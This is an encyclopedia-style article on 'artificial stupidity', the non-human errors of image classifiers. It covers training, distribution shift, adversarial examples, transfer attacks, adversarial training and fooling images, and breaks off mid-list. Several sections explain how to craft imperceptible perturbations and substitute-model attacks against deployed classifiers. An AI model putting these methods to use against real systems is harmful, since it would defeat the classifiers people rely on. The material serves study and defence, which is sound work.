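# Artificial stupidity: errors that machine-learning systems make and people would not

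## How machines learn categories, and what makes an error non-human

Artificial stupidity is a pattern of errors that a machine-learning system makes and that people, given the same input and task, would rarely make. A system can show this pattern and still perform well overall. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, trained a program to distinguish 37 breeds of cat and dog and ran it on 18,500 photographs from the web. It named the right breed in about 77% of them, which is probably better than most pet owners would do. It mistook a cat for a dog or a dog for a cat in 1,843 of the photographs, close to one in ten.

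A program of this kind is a classifier. It assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of categories, using rules it learned from labelled examples. The way it learns those rules explains much of why such a capable program can still get the species wrong.

### Training a classifier

The breed classifier learned from 7,393 photographs, nearly 200 per breed, each labelled with its breed. To a computer a photograph is a grid of numbers, and the classifier is a neural network that turns those numbers into an answer. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (Bishop, 2021) describes the basic unit of such networks, which goes back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in 1943. The unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and fires if the sum is zero or more. Modern networks use a graded response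 instead of all-or-nothing firing. They stack the units in layers, with each layer's output becoming the next layer's input, and they learn by changing the weights.

The last layer produces one raw number per category. A formula called the softmax converts these numbers into scores by raising the constant e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total of the results. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Suppose a classifier has only three categories (husky, malamute and Persian cat) and a photograph of a malamute produces the raw numbers 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The scores are then 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier labels the photograph "husky", and 0.66 is its confidence.

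The next step is to calculate the loss, a number that measures how bad the answer was. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the right category. The malamute got 0.24, so the loss is about 1.4. A score of 0.9 would have given a loss of 0.1, and a score of 0.01 would have given 4.6.

To reduce the loss, the training program works out a slope for every weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The full list of slopes is the gradient. It points in the direction in which the loss climbs most steeply, so the program moves every weight a small step the other way:

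new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate keeps the steps small. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates set it to 0.001 and used a version of the rule that adapts the step size to each weight. In the malamute example, the slope for each of the three raw numbers equals the category's score minus its target (1 for the right category, 0 for the others). The slopes are 0.66 for the husky, −0.76 for the malamute and 0.10 for the Persian. A step against the gradient therefore raises the malamute's number and lowers the other two, the husky's more than the Persian's. The program repeats this over the whole training set, usually many times, until the loss stops falling. Engineers often stop sooner, because a network that trains for too long starts to fit chance details of its training examples.

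### What the loss leaves open

The loss depends only on the score for the right category. A second classifier that also gives the malamute 0.24 but gives the Persian cat 0.66 has the same loss of 1.4, although people would understand mistaking a malamute for a husky and find mistaking it for a cat absurd. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates consider this the core of the problem. They argue that because training penalises all wrong categories alike, a classifier can reach high accuracy and still tend to make errors that make no sense to people.

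Of the 4,280 errors on the web photographs, 43% confused a cat with a dog. With 12 cat breeds and 25 dog breeds, the figure would be about 45% if wrong answers were picked at random and the errors fell evenly over the breeds. This fits a loss that treats all wrong answers alike, but the loss cannot be the full explanation. In *The Limitations of Data, ML & Us*, Baeza-Yates (2026) gives figures for an earlier test with the same numbers of cat and dog breeds, in which the classifier was 93% accurate and only 8 of its 241 errors confused the two species. Breeds of one species look alike, which usually keeps mistakes within the species even though the loss does not penalize other mistakes more. The two tests may have differed in several ways, but one plausible cause of the gap is that the later one used web photographs, while the training images came from a curated collection.

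The loss also does not measure which cues a model uses, where a cue is a property of an input that a person or a model uses to reach an answer. If every malamute in the training set stands in snow, a classifier that responds to white ground can end up with the same low loss as one that responds to the shape of the muzzle. The snow would be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Training rewards right answers on inputs from the training distribution, the range and frequency of inputs from which the examples came. Which cues the model uses to produce those answers depends on chance, the design of the network and what is easiest to learn.

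A classifier's confidence score may not match the probability that its answer is right. The loss keeps shrinking as the score for the right category approaches 1, so long training tends to push scores towards the extremes, whether or not the classifier's accuracy on new inputs justifies it. One can check by collecting all the answers with a confidence near 0.9 and counting how many are right. If the share is far from nine in ten, the score is not a probability of being right. In *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) had to rescale the raw similarity scores of two face-recognition models before they could read them as probabilities.

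A fixed list of categories can also cause errors. Falk's *Artificial Stupidity* discusses GoogLeNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2014 and sorts every picture into one of 1,000 categories. If a picture shows something that is not on the list, the 1,000 scores still add up to 1. One of them is still the highest, and the classifier cannot answer "none of these".

### When the inputs change

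Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it meets in use. It takes several forms.

The inputs may change while the right answers stay the same. A fingerprint reader is in effect a classifier with two categories, owner and stranger. *You Call This Artificial "Intelligence"?*, a collection of AI failures from the American research organisation MITRE, describes a woman who fitted a $3 screen protector to her phone and found that anybody's fingerprint would then unlock it. The reader was now scanning prints through a sheet of plastic, but it should still have rejected strangers.

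The frequencies of the categories may change. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of malignant skin lesions and raises a false alarm on 10% of benign ones. In a specialist clinic where 300 of every 1,000 lesions are malignant, it raises 340 alarms per 1,000 lesions, and 270 of them are correct. In a phone app for the general public, where perhaps 10 of every 1,000 are malignant, the same classifier raises 108 alarms, and 9 of them are correct. Each kind of lesion looks the same in both settings, and the classifier's error rate on each kind is also the same.

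The relation between a cue and a category may also change. Before 2020, a masked face at a bank counter was decent evidence of a robbery, but during the pandemic ordinary customers wore masks too. A classifier trained on the older footage would have kept mistaking them for robbers.

In practice these changes often occur together, but they need different repairs. If only the frequencies have changed, an engineer who knows the new ones can multiply each category's score by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one and then rescale the scores, without retraining the model. This correction doesn't work for the bank camera, where somebody has to label new footage.

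People can also make mistakes under distribution shift. A doctor who moves from the specialist clinic to general practice may suspect cancer too often for a while, for much the same reason as the app.

### Deciding that an error is non-human

Strangeness is an imperfect test of whether an error is non-human. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI mistakes differ from human ones in their weirdness rather than their frequency or severity. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge and are often aware of those limits, while a chatbot can be as confident about something absurd as about something true. But Schneier and Sanders also caution that some of the weirdness is more human than it looks. Chatbots change their answers when the wording of a question changes slightly, and so do people in opinion polls.

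A better definition of a non-human error refers to the answers people actually give. The computer scientists Ricardo Baeza-Yates and Marina Estévez-Almenzar proposed a formal version in 2022, which Baeza-Yates draws as a diagram of overlapping sets. Within the space of possible answers to a problem, one set holds the correct answers, another the answers people give, and a third the model's predictions. A non-human error is a wrong prediction that is not among the answers people give. In symbols, if c is the correct answer to an input x and H(x) is the set of answers people give to x, the model's answer m is a non-human error when m ≠ c and m is not in H(x).

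The difficulty is that somebody has to measure H(x). Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates avoid this by counting any error that crosses from cat to dog, or from malignant to benign, as non-human. This is reasonable for pets, but for skin lesions it is really a rule about harm, and they acknowledge that people may make some of those errors too. The rule can still be used to correct errors. They added a second program that flags probable errors and a third that predicts whether a flagged error crosses the boundary, in which case the system switches to its highest-scoring category on the other side. This removed 34.1% of the errors that crossed the boundary on skin lesions, 12.6% on prostate tissue and only about 7.7% on the pets.

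Measuring H(x) directly requires volunteers. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues showed people 543 pairs of face photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. At least one of their two models had failed on 363 of the pairs. People wrongly matched fewer than 5% of the pairs that showed different people, even though a model had failed on more than half of those pairs. False matches are therefore good candidates for non-human errors, though people were also less sure on these pairs and more often chose "Probably not" instead of "No". Volunteers failed to match about 30% of the pairs that showed the same person, mostly pairs that the models had also missed.

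There is a catch, however. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues call a model's error "human-like" if people would tend to make it as well, and they make this conditional on people being consistent. On the pairs that a model got wrong, their volunteers agreed with one another no more than chance would produce. Each pair also had only three judges. If all three are right, the true rate of human error on that pair could still be as high as 63% before such a result became a one-in-twenty fluke. With a hundred judges the limit drops to 3%. Three judges per pair can show that people seldom make a certain type of mistake, but they can hardly show that one particular mistake was non-human. (Whether people and models fail on the same inputs more often than their accuracies alone would produce is a separate quantity, called error consistency.)

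The human control group also has to do the same task as the machine. A network often receives a picture shrunk to a few hundred pixels a side, so a person who studies the full-size original has an easier job. People given only a glance make errors that they would correct if given half a minute, and people allowed to answer "not sure" can avoid blunders that a forced choice would bring out. The comparison in the face study was slightly uneven because volunteers had five answers, with "Not sure" in the middle, while a threshold split the models' scores into two groups.

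The psychologist Chaz Firestone has turned such worries into three requirements, which *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises: give the machine the human's limits, give the human the machine's limits, and fit the task to whoever performs it. The conditions cannot be made completely equal. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022) points out that a driver watching for pedestrians cannot set aside everything else they know about how pedestrians behave.

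Human baselines are often missing or poorly documented. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for vision-language models, which take in images and text and can answer questions about pictures. Only 49 of the reports give a human baseline, and of those, only one states a time limit and only one states the screen resolution. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, criticizes many researchers for treating the score of some group of people on an improvised test as "human accuracy". A claim that "no human would do this" is therefore often a guess. It is a safe guess when the task is telling cats from dogs, but it may not be for a blurred photograph or a trick question.

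### Other uses of the phrase

"Artificial stupidity" has had other meanings. Game programmers use the term for opponents that they weaken on purpose, such as a chess program that sometimes plays a weaker move so that a beginner has a chance. The best of these errors look like mistakes a person would make.

Critics use "artificial stupidity", or a similar phrase, as a verdict on AI. Bishop holds that computers cannot understand anything, because computation is the wrong kind of process to produce understanding. He rejects the milder view of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who blames AI's errors on curve fitting and would add causal reasoning to fix them. Bishop's thesis would apply equally to a machine that never mistook a cat for a dog, so evidence about errors can do little to settle it.

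Falk, a literary scholar, explains the pattern of errors with a distinction borrowed from Kant. Stupidity of understanding is lacking the concepts one needs, while stupidity of judgement is having the concepts but misapplying them, as when Facebook's software finds a "face" that is really a picture on somebody's T-shirt. On this account, a system that learns more categories also has more categories to misapply. In his view, GoogLeNet has enough concepts but no way to determine when they apply. As evidence, he points to how easily one can mislead such networks by pasting one picture into another, turning an object round, or altering a few pixels too slightly for anyone to notice.

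## Photographs altered too slightly for people to notice

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They adjusted the pixel values of photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, until it classified them as ostriches. The typical adjustment was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

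This was surprising because AlexNet did well on photographs it had never seen, so it seemed safe to assume it would give the same answer to two nearly identical pictures.

Szegedy and colleagues reversed training by keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting the pixel values, looking for the smallest change that produced a chosen wrong label. Nobody can compute that change exactly for a large network, so their program minimised the sum of the change's size and the loss for the wrong label. For every image they tried, it found a close look-alike that the network mislabelled.

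Another experiment compared these changes with random noise, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When noise made the digits hardly readable to people, the networks still classified about half of them correctly. The deliberate changes were about a sixteenth as large, yet the networks they targeted got none of the digits right, so the direction of a change evidently matters much more than its size.

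The usual definition fits in one line. Write f(x) for the category that a classifier gives to an input x, c for the right category and δ for the change. If f(x) = c, then x + δ is an adversarial example when

f(x + δ) ≠ c and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for the size of the change, and ε is the limit on it. Some researchers measure size as the overall length of δ, others as the largest change to any single value. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the most common limit for small photographs, which lets each value change by at most 8/255 of its range. A colour image stores three values between 0 and 255 for each pixel, so each value can change by at most eight levels, or about 3%.

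This formula does not include a human observer. Researchers choose ε on the assumption that people should still give the original answer. That assumption is usually safe, although experiments with people qualify it slightly.

### How tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in rare pockets scattered among ordinary images, much as the rational numbers are among the reals. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation that requires only a weighted sum.

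Suppose a classifier takes photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel it has 150,528 inputs, and the raw number for a category is a weighted sum of them. Suppose also that the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every input that has a positive weight by 1/255 and lower every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change now pushes the raw number up:

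150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the effects cancel out. The typical total then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The aligned change has almost 400 times the effect of the random one, though both alter every value by one brightness level. In the earlier example with three categories, the Persian cat category had a raw number of 0.1 and a score of 0.10 for a photograph of a malamute. If the other two raw numbers stay the same, adding the aligned change's 5.9 to the Persian cat's raw number raises its score to 0.98, while adding the random change's 0.015 leaves the score at 0.10.

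People find it hard to picture how small effects add up across thousands of dimensions because they live in three. If the image had only 784 values and the weights were the same size, the attacker could move the raw number by just 0.03.

A real network is not one weighted sum, of course. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers build networks from units that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. If a network is nearly linear around a given photograph, an attacker can treat it as a weighted sum and use the slopes in place of the weights. They called this the fast gradient sign method:

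δ = ε × sign(slope of the loss with respect to each input value)

The attack changes an image in a single step meant to increase the model's error, whereas training adjusts the model in many steps to reduce it. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" applied this method to a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet had recognised, changing each value by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence.

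The method also worked on whole test sets. On the handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the brightness range, a simple one-layer classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

The success of such a crude method is good evidence for the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues also increased ε gradually along one direction and found that the model gave wrong answers over long, unbroken ranges of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that wrong answers occur only in rare pockets.

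The large number of inputs cannot be the full explanation. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a task in which a classifier must tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones. Each image has thousands of values, but the evidence for the right answer also adds up over all of them, so a simple weighted sum can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per value, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. Nakkiran then trained a neural network on 10,000 such images, about a tenth of them mislabelled, until it fitted nearly all the labels. Changing each value by 0.01 was then enough to flip almost any answer. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, so fitting the wrong labels made it vulnerable.

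### Why one image fools several models

An image altered to fool one model often fools others too, a property known as transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits in half and trained networks on each half. They altered test images to fool one network, then enlarged the changes to about a tenth of the brightness range. A network of the same design trained on the other half got 43% of these images wrong, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. Without the enlargement, the error rates were 5.9% for altered images and 2.4% for noise.

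Altered images that fool one model can also fool another, so an attacker who cannot inspect a company's model can train a substitute, alter images to fool it, and try them on the company's model.

The linear explanation accounts for part of this. A change does damage as long as it points roughly the right way, even if it doesn't match a model's slopes exactly. Suppose a second model's weights have the same average size as the first model's but the same sign for only 60% of the inputs. The change designed for the first model then moves the second model's raw number by about 1.2, which is a fifth of 5.9 but still nearly 80 times the effect of random changes.

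Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they took images altered to fool a deep network and showed them to a simple linear one. When both networks were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A different type of model, which responds only to inputs close to certain stored patterns, chose the same wrong digit as the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer but does not explain all of it.

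### Cues that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that a classifier can be vulnerable to slight alterations because it has learned its task well. According to the paper, photographs contain patterns that predict the category but that people cannot see, and a tiny change can reverse them. Training rewards a classifier only for predicting the right category, so it has no reason to prefer ears or tails to these patterns.

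Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as dog, frog and truck. It had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the photographs.
2. Alter each training photograph slightly, so that the classifier gives it a chosen wrong label. A picture of a dog, for instance, now gets the answer "frog".
3. Store the altered photograph under the wrong label. To a person, the new training set looks like a collection of plainly mislabelled pictures.
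4. Train a new model from scratch on this set, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In one, they gave each picture a wrong label chosen at random. In the other, they gave each category its own wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled "frog". They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of the ImageNet collection.

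| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed version is stronger evidence because the visible content of its pictures is misleading. A model that learned what people see in them would call ordinary dogs frogs and score close to zero. The new model was right on 43.7% of the test photographs, so the tiny changes must have carried real information about frogs, which the model could use to recognise frogs in unaltered pictures.

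Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features and define them for a task with two categories. Let y be +1 for one category and −1 for the other, and let f(x) be the strength of a cue in the image x. The cue is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, and robustly useful if that average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Suppose ear shape has an average of 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by 0.1. The average is then 0.7, so ear shape still points to the right category. A faint texture with an average of 0.3 is useful but not robust if an attacker can lower that average by 0.5, because it falls to −0.2 and the texture then points to the wrong category.

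Invisible cues of this kind still help the model classify photographs it has never seen, whereas the snow behind the malamutes is no help when a malamute is photographed indoors. But the test photographs come from the same collection as the training ones, so some of the cues may reflect that collection more than frogs in general.

According to the theory, transfer happens because models trained on similar photographs pick up the same invisible cues, so one change can reverse a cue for all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from those pictures also tended to be fooled most often by images altered to fool the original classifier.

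In a further experiment, researchers tried to remove the invisible cues. They built new training images that kept only the cues used by a model that already resisted small changes. An ordinary network trained on those images with a standard method became fairly resistant too. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not just on the network's design or the training method.

### Replies to the experiment

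*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments that the online journal *Distill* published after inviting other researchers to test the claims. Two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but both repeated the relabelling experiment successfully, and the disagreement was over how to interpret the result.

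The small changes might have added faint traces of visible cues. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a simple linear model that could use only cues that resist small changes. Trained on the random version, it reached 23.5% on ordinary photographs, clearly better than guessing, so some of the 63.3% may come from visible cues. Trained on the fixed version, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so this objection does not undermine the stronger result.

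Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the experiment works without altering any pictures. He trained a network briefly, until it classified about 63% of the test photographs correctly, and ran it on the 50,000 training photographs. He kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new network trained only on these mistakes classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly. He also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels recognised 91% of real handwritten digits.

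Wallace argues that a model's mistakes reveal how it works, so a second model trained on them can partly reconstruct the first. If so, the relabelling experiment is better evidence about copying models than about photographs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answer in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the second model copies the cues the first one uses. If a half-trained network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network can learn from that horse that green suggests frogs. Real frog pictures often do have green backgrounds. Copying helps on ordinary photographs only if the copied cues help predict what those photographs show.

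Nakkiran's comment is harder to reconcile with the theory. He searched for changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These changes fooled the target 98.6% of the time and a fresh network only 0.8% of the time, while ordinary adversarial changes fooled the fresh network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the fixed version of the relabelling experiment with his changes, the new model was right on just 2.5% of ordinary photographs. It had learned to call dogs frogs, as a person would have from that training set. So some adversarial examples contain no useful cues and are just faults of one network. Ilyas's team replied that they had never meant to rule out such faults. They also noted that Nakkiran's images neither transfer nor teach anything useful, as one would expect if shared cues cause transfer.

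Nakkiran's repetition with ordinary adversarial changes also compared the strength of the invisible and visible cues. When each value could change by at most 8/255, the new model gave 23.7% of ordinary photographs the correct label, which it had learned from the invisible cues, and gave 40.4% the label it had learned from the visible content. When the limit was on the overall length of the change, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Models do learn cues that people cannot see, but whether they rely on them more than on visible ones seems to depend on the type and size of the changes.

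### Networks that store too many features

A newer explanation attributes the weakness to how networks store information. In this research, a feature is a property that a network represents internally, such as fur or a curved edge, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the units' outputs. A layer with 500 units has 500 dimensions, so it has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. But because most features are absent from most images, a network can fit in many more directions that are only nearly at right angles, which researchers call superposition.

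The drawback is interference, which makes every feature whose direction overlaps with an active feature appear slightly active too. Ordinary images contain few features at once, so the interference stays small and the network can learn to ignore weak signals. But an attacker can make the interference add up. Suppose the feature for "beak" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 unrelated features. Activating each of these by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the beak signal, but together they add 1.0, which may be as much as a real beak would. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear argument, with features in place of pixels, and an attacker can do this at each layer.

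*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small artificial networks became more vulnerable as they packed in more features per dimension, but made no firm claim about how far this applied to real ones. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this work in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using toy networks that had to squeeze 100 features through 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer caused a network to pack in more of them, which generally made it more vulnerable, apart from one odd dip where features pair up in opposite directions. When they trained the toy networks to resist attack, the networks packed in fewer features.

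Superposition is harder to study in real networks because nobody can measure it directly or adjust it. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that try to break a layer's output into separate features. The autoencoders worked better on versions of ResNet18, a common image classifier, that had been trained to resist attacks, which suggests that features in those versions were less crowded. In the last layer Gorton and Lewis examined, strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features as unaltered images did.

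This is suggestive, but the ResNet18 comparison also fits the theory of invisible cues. A network that has learned to ignore those cues has fewer features to store, so its layers would be less crowded even if crowding had never caused the problem. Both accounts may also be right. Gorton and Lewis think the altered pixels in the relabelling experiment encode overlapping combinations of useful features, but they acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the vulnerability in real networks comes from superposition. Salvatore and colleagues favour a geometric explanation, in which learned categories extend in far more dimensions than human ones. Researchers still do not agree on the cause after more than a decade of work.

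### Training on the attacks

Several simple defences do not work. When Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the answers of twelve networks, attacks on the whole group still caused errors on 91.1% of digits. Adding random noise to the training images hardly helped either, with error rates of 86% to 90%. The linear argument predicts that noise will hardly help, because random changes almost never point in the direction that causes errors.

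What does help is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. In the modern form, the aim is to find weights that minimise

the average over the training images of [ the largest loss that any allowed δ can cause ]

The training program attacks its own model at every training step. It takes a batch of images and changes their pixel values slightly in the direction that increases the loss, then brings any value that has passed the limit back within it. After repeating both operations several times, it adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Old attacks become less effective as the weights change, so the program has to make new ones for the next batch. With ten attack steps per batch, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing as training without them.

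Goodfellow and colleagues tested an early version of adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data. Using their one-step attack to alter the digits, they reduced the network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary digits improved slightly.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes an add-on to the method, reports a modest loss and calls it a common trade-off. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary models of the same design and finds that a substantial loss remains.

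The two theories explain this loss of accuracy differently. If invisible cues help to predict the category, a model that has to ignore them loses useful information. If superposition causes the fragility, a robust model has to store fewer features and so behaves like a smaller network. Neither theory implies that the loss is inevitable in every task. Ilyas and colleagues construct an artificial task in which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

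### Robust accuracy in 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within a set limit. It is difficult to measure because nobody can try every allowed change. Instead, researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed where these failed. Even careful researchers can conclude that a defence works because they tested it with too weak an attack. The usual safeguard is AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that the public leaderboard RobustBench uses to rank models.

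In a copy of the RobustBench table from about 2024, on the *Initial Query* page of the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini's website, the top entry is a 2023 model with 71.07% robust accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where each value can change by at most 8/255. The best robust accuracy in 2026 is therefore at least 71%. Progress has been slow, since a model from October 2020 had already reached 65.9%.

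| Models | Photographs | Limit per value | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network tested by Salvatore and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% |
| Robust models in *VanillaBench* | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 82–94% | 27–64% |
| RobustBench leader, about 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Robust models in *VanillaBench* | ImageNet | 4/255 | 50–84% | 26–64% |

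The top model on RobustBench loses little accuracy on unaltered pictures, but it is a very large network for such small pictures, and its training included 50 million synthetic images. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and far more categories, even the best model in *VanillaBench* fails on more than a third of the pictures when the alterations are kept to half the limit.

Adversarial training has reduced this failure from complete to partial. An attacker can still fool the top-ranked model on RobustBench on more than a quarter of the test photographs by changing each pixel value by at most 3%. Salvatore and colleagues judge that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

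These scores also apply only to small changes in pixel values. A robust accuracy of 71% does not measure how well a classifier handles photographs taken in fog or from unusual angles. In their comment on the relabelling experiment, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued that researchers should take a broader view of robustness, because invisible cues are one case of models relying on superficial correlations. Ilyas's team agreed that small pixel changes are a tiny part of what a classifier ought to withstand.

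## Meaningless images classified with high confidence

A fooling image is a picture that means nothing to people but that a classifier labels with high confidence. Unlike an adversarial example, it need not start from a real photograph. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed that such images are easy to make. Some of its images looked like television static, yet AlexNet labelled them as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence.

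### Breeding images for a classifier

Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. For each category, their program stores the image that the classifier has scored highest so far. At each step it picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the classifier on the result. The new image replaces the stored one in any category where it scores higher. The program selects images only by the classifier's scores, so they don't have to look like real photographs.

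In one version, the program started from static and changed pixel values separately. Against a network that recognizes handwritten digits, it needed fewer than 50 generations to produce, for every digit, static that the network classified as that digit with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, which has 1,000 ImageNet categories, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was only 21.59%, although images for 45 categories reached at least 99%.

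In the other version, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in these patterned images was 88.11%, about the same as for real photographs.

People who know the label given to a patterned image can often see the connection. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. The search only has to find features that distinguish baseballs from the other 999 categories, so it can leave out the rest of the ball. Many of the images also repeat one element, and removing the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that these networks tend to learn parts of objects rather than their overall structure.

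"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" also describes retraining the networks with an extra category for fooling images. This failed with handwritten digits, as the search still found new images that scored 99.99% after 15 rounds of retraining. With ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, made with the same kind of pattern generator, in the new category. It had learned to detect the generator's style, which would not help against fooling images made in some other way.

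Their main explanation is that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, including the parts that contain no photographs. The region it assigns to a category may be far larger than the region that category's training photographs occupy. An image deep inside the assigned region can then get a high score even if it is nothing like those photographs.

### Confidence from a few pixels

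Fooling images are artificial, but researchers at MIT found a similar problem using only pixels from real photographs. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) defines overinterpretation as finding strong evidence for a category in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

One program blanks out a photograph pixel by pixel, each time choosing the pixel whose loss lowers the classifier's confidence least. It looks for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the confidence above a chosen threshold. For CIFAR-10 photographs and a threshold of 99%, that set averaged less than 5% of the image, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels.

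A program kept only 5% of the pixels in each photograph, picking them to preserve the answer of a ResNet18 network trained on whole photographs. The network got 94.8% of these fragments right, almost the same as its 95.2% on whole photographs. Four volunteers named the right category for 19.2% of the fragments, where guessing would give 10% and people score roughly 94% on whole pictures. Picking the pixels this way favours the network in the comparison. A second ResNet18, trained in the same way, got only 25.8% of the same fragments right.

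Carter and colleagues then trained new networks only on fragments, and these classified about 95% of test fragments correctly. The researchers concluded that the fragments contain real statistical patterns. However, the first network's answers determined which pixels were kept, so the positions of the pixels may have revealed those answers. Networks trained on a randomly chosen 5% of each image's pixels, which avoids this problem, were right 50% to 54% of the time. A few dozen scattered pixels therefore contain a lot of information, though probably less than the 95% suggests.

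On ImageNet, a network needed on average only 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and those pixels clustered near the borders, where the main object seldom is. For a pizza, they came from the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they came from the sky. Such cues work within ImageNet because, for example, its photographs of traffic lights tend to include sky.

Two remedies helped somewhat. Averaging the answers of several networks increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer, and so did blanking out a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing. Blanking out pixels also raised ResNet18's accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs from 75.1% to 80.4%, but lowered its accuracy on clean ones by about one percentage point.

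### The dimension of a learned category

In March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues measured how far learned categories extend beyond photographs. They proceeded in three steps:

1. Define the category "cat" as the set of all possible images that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.
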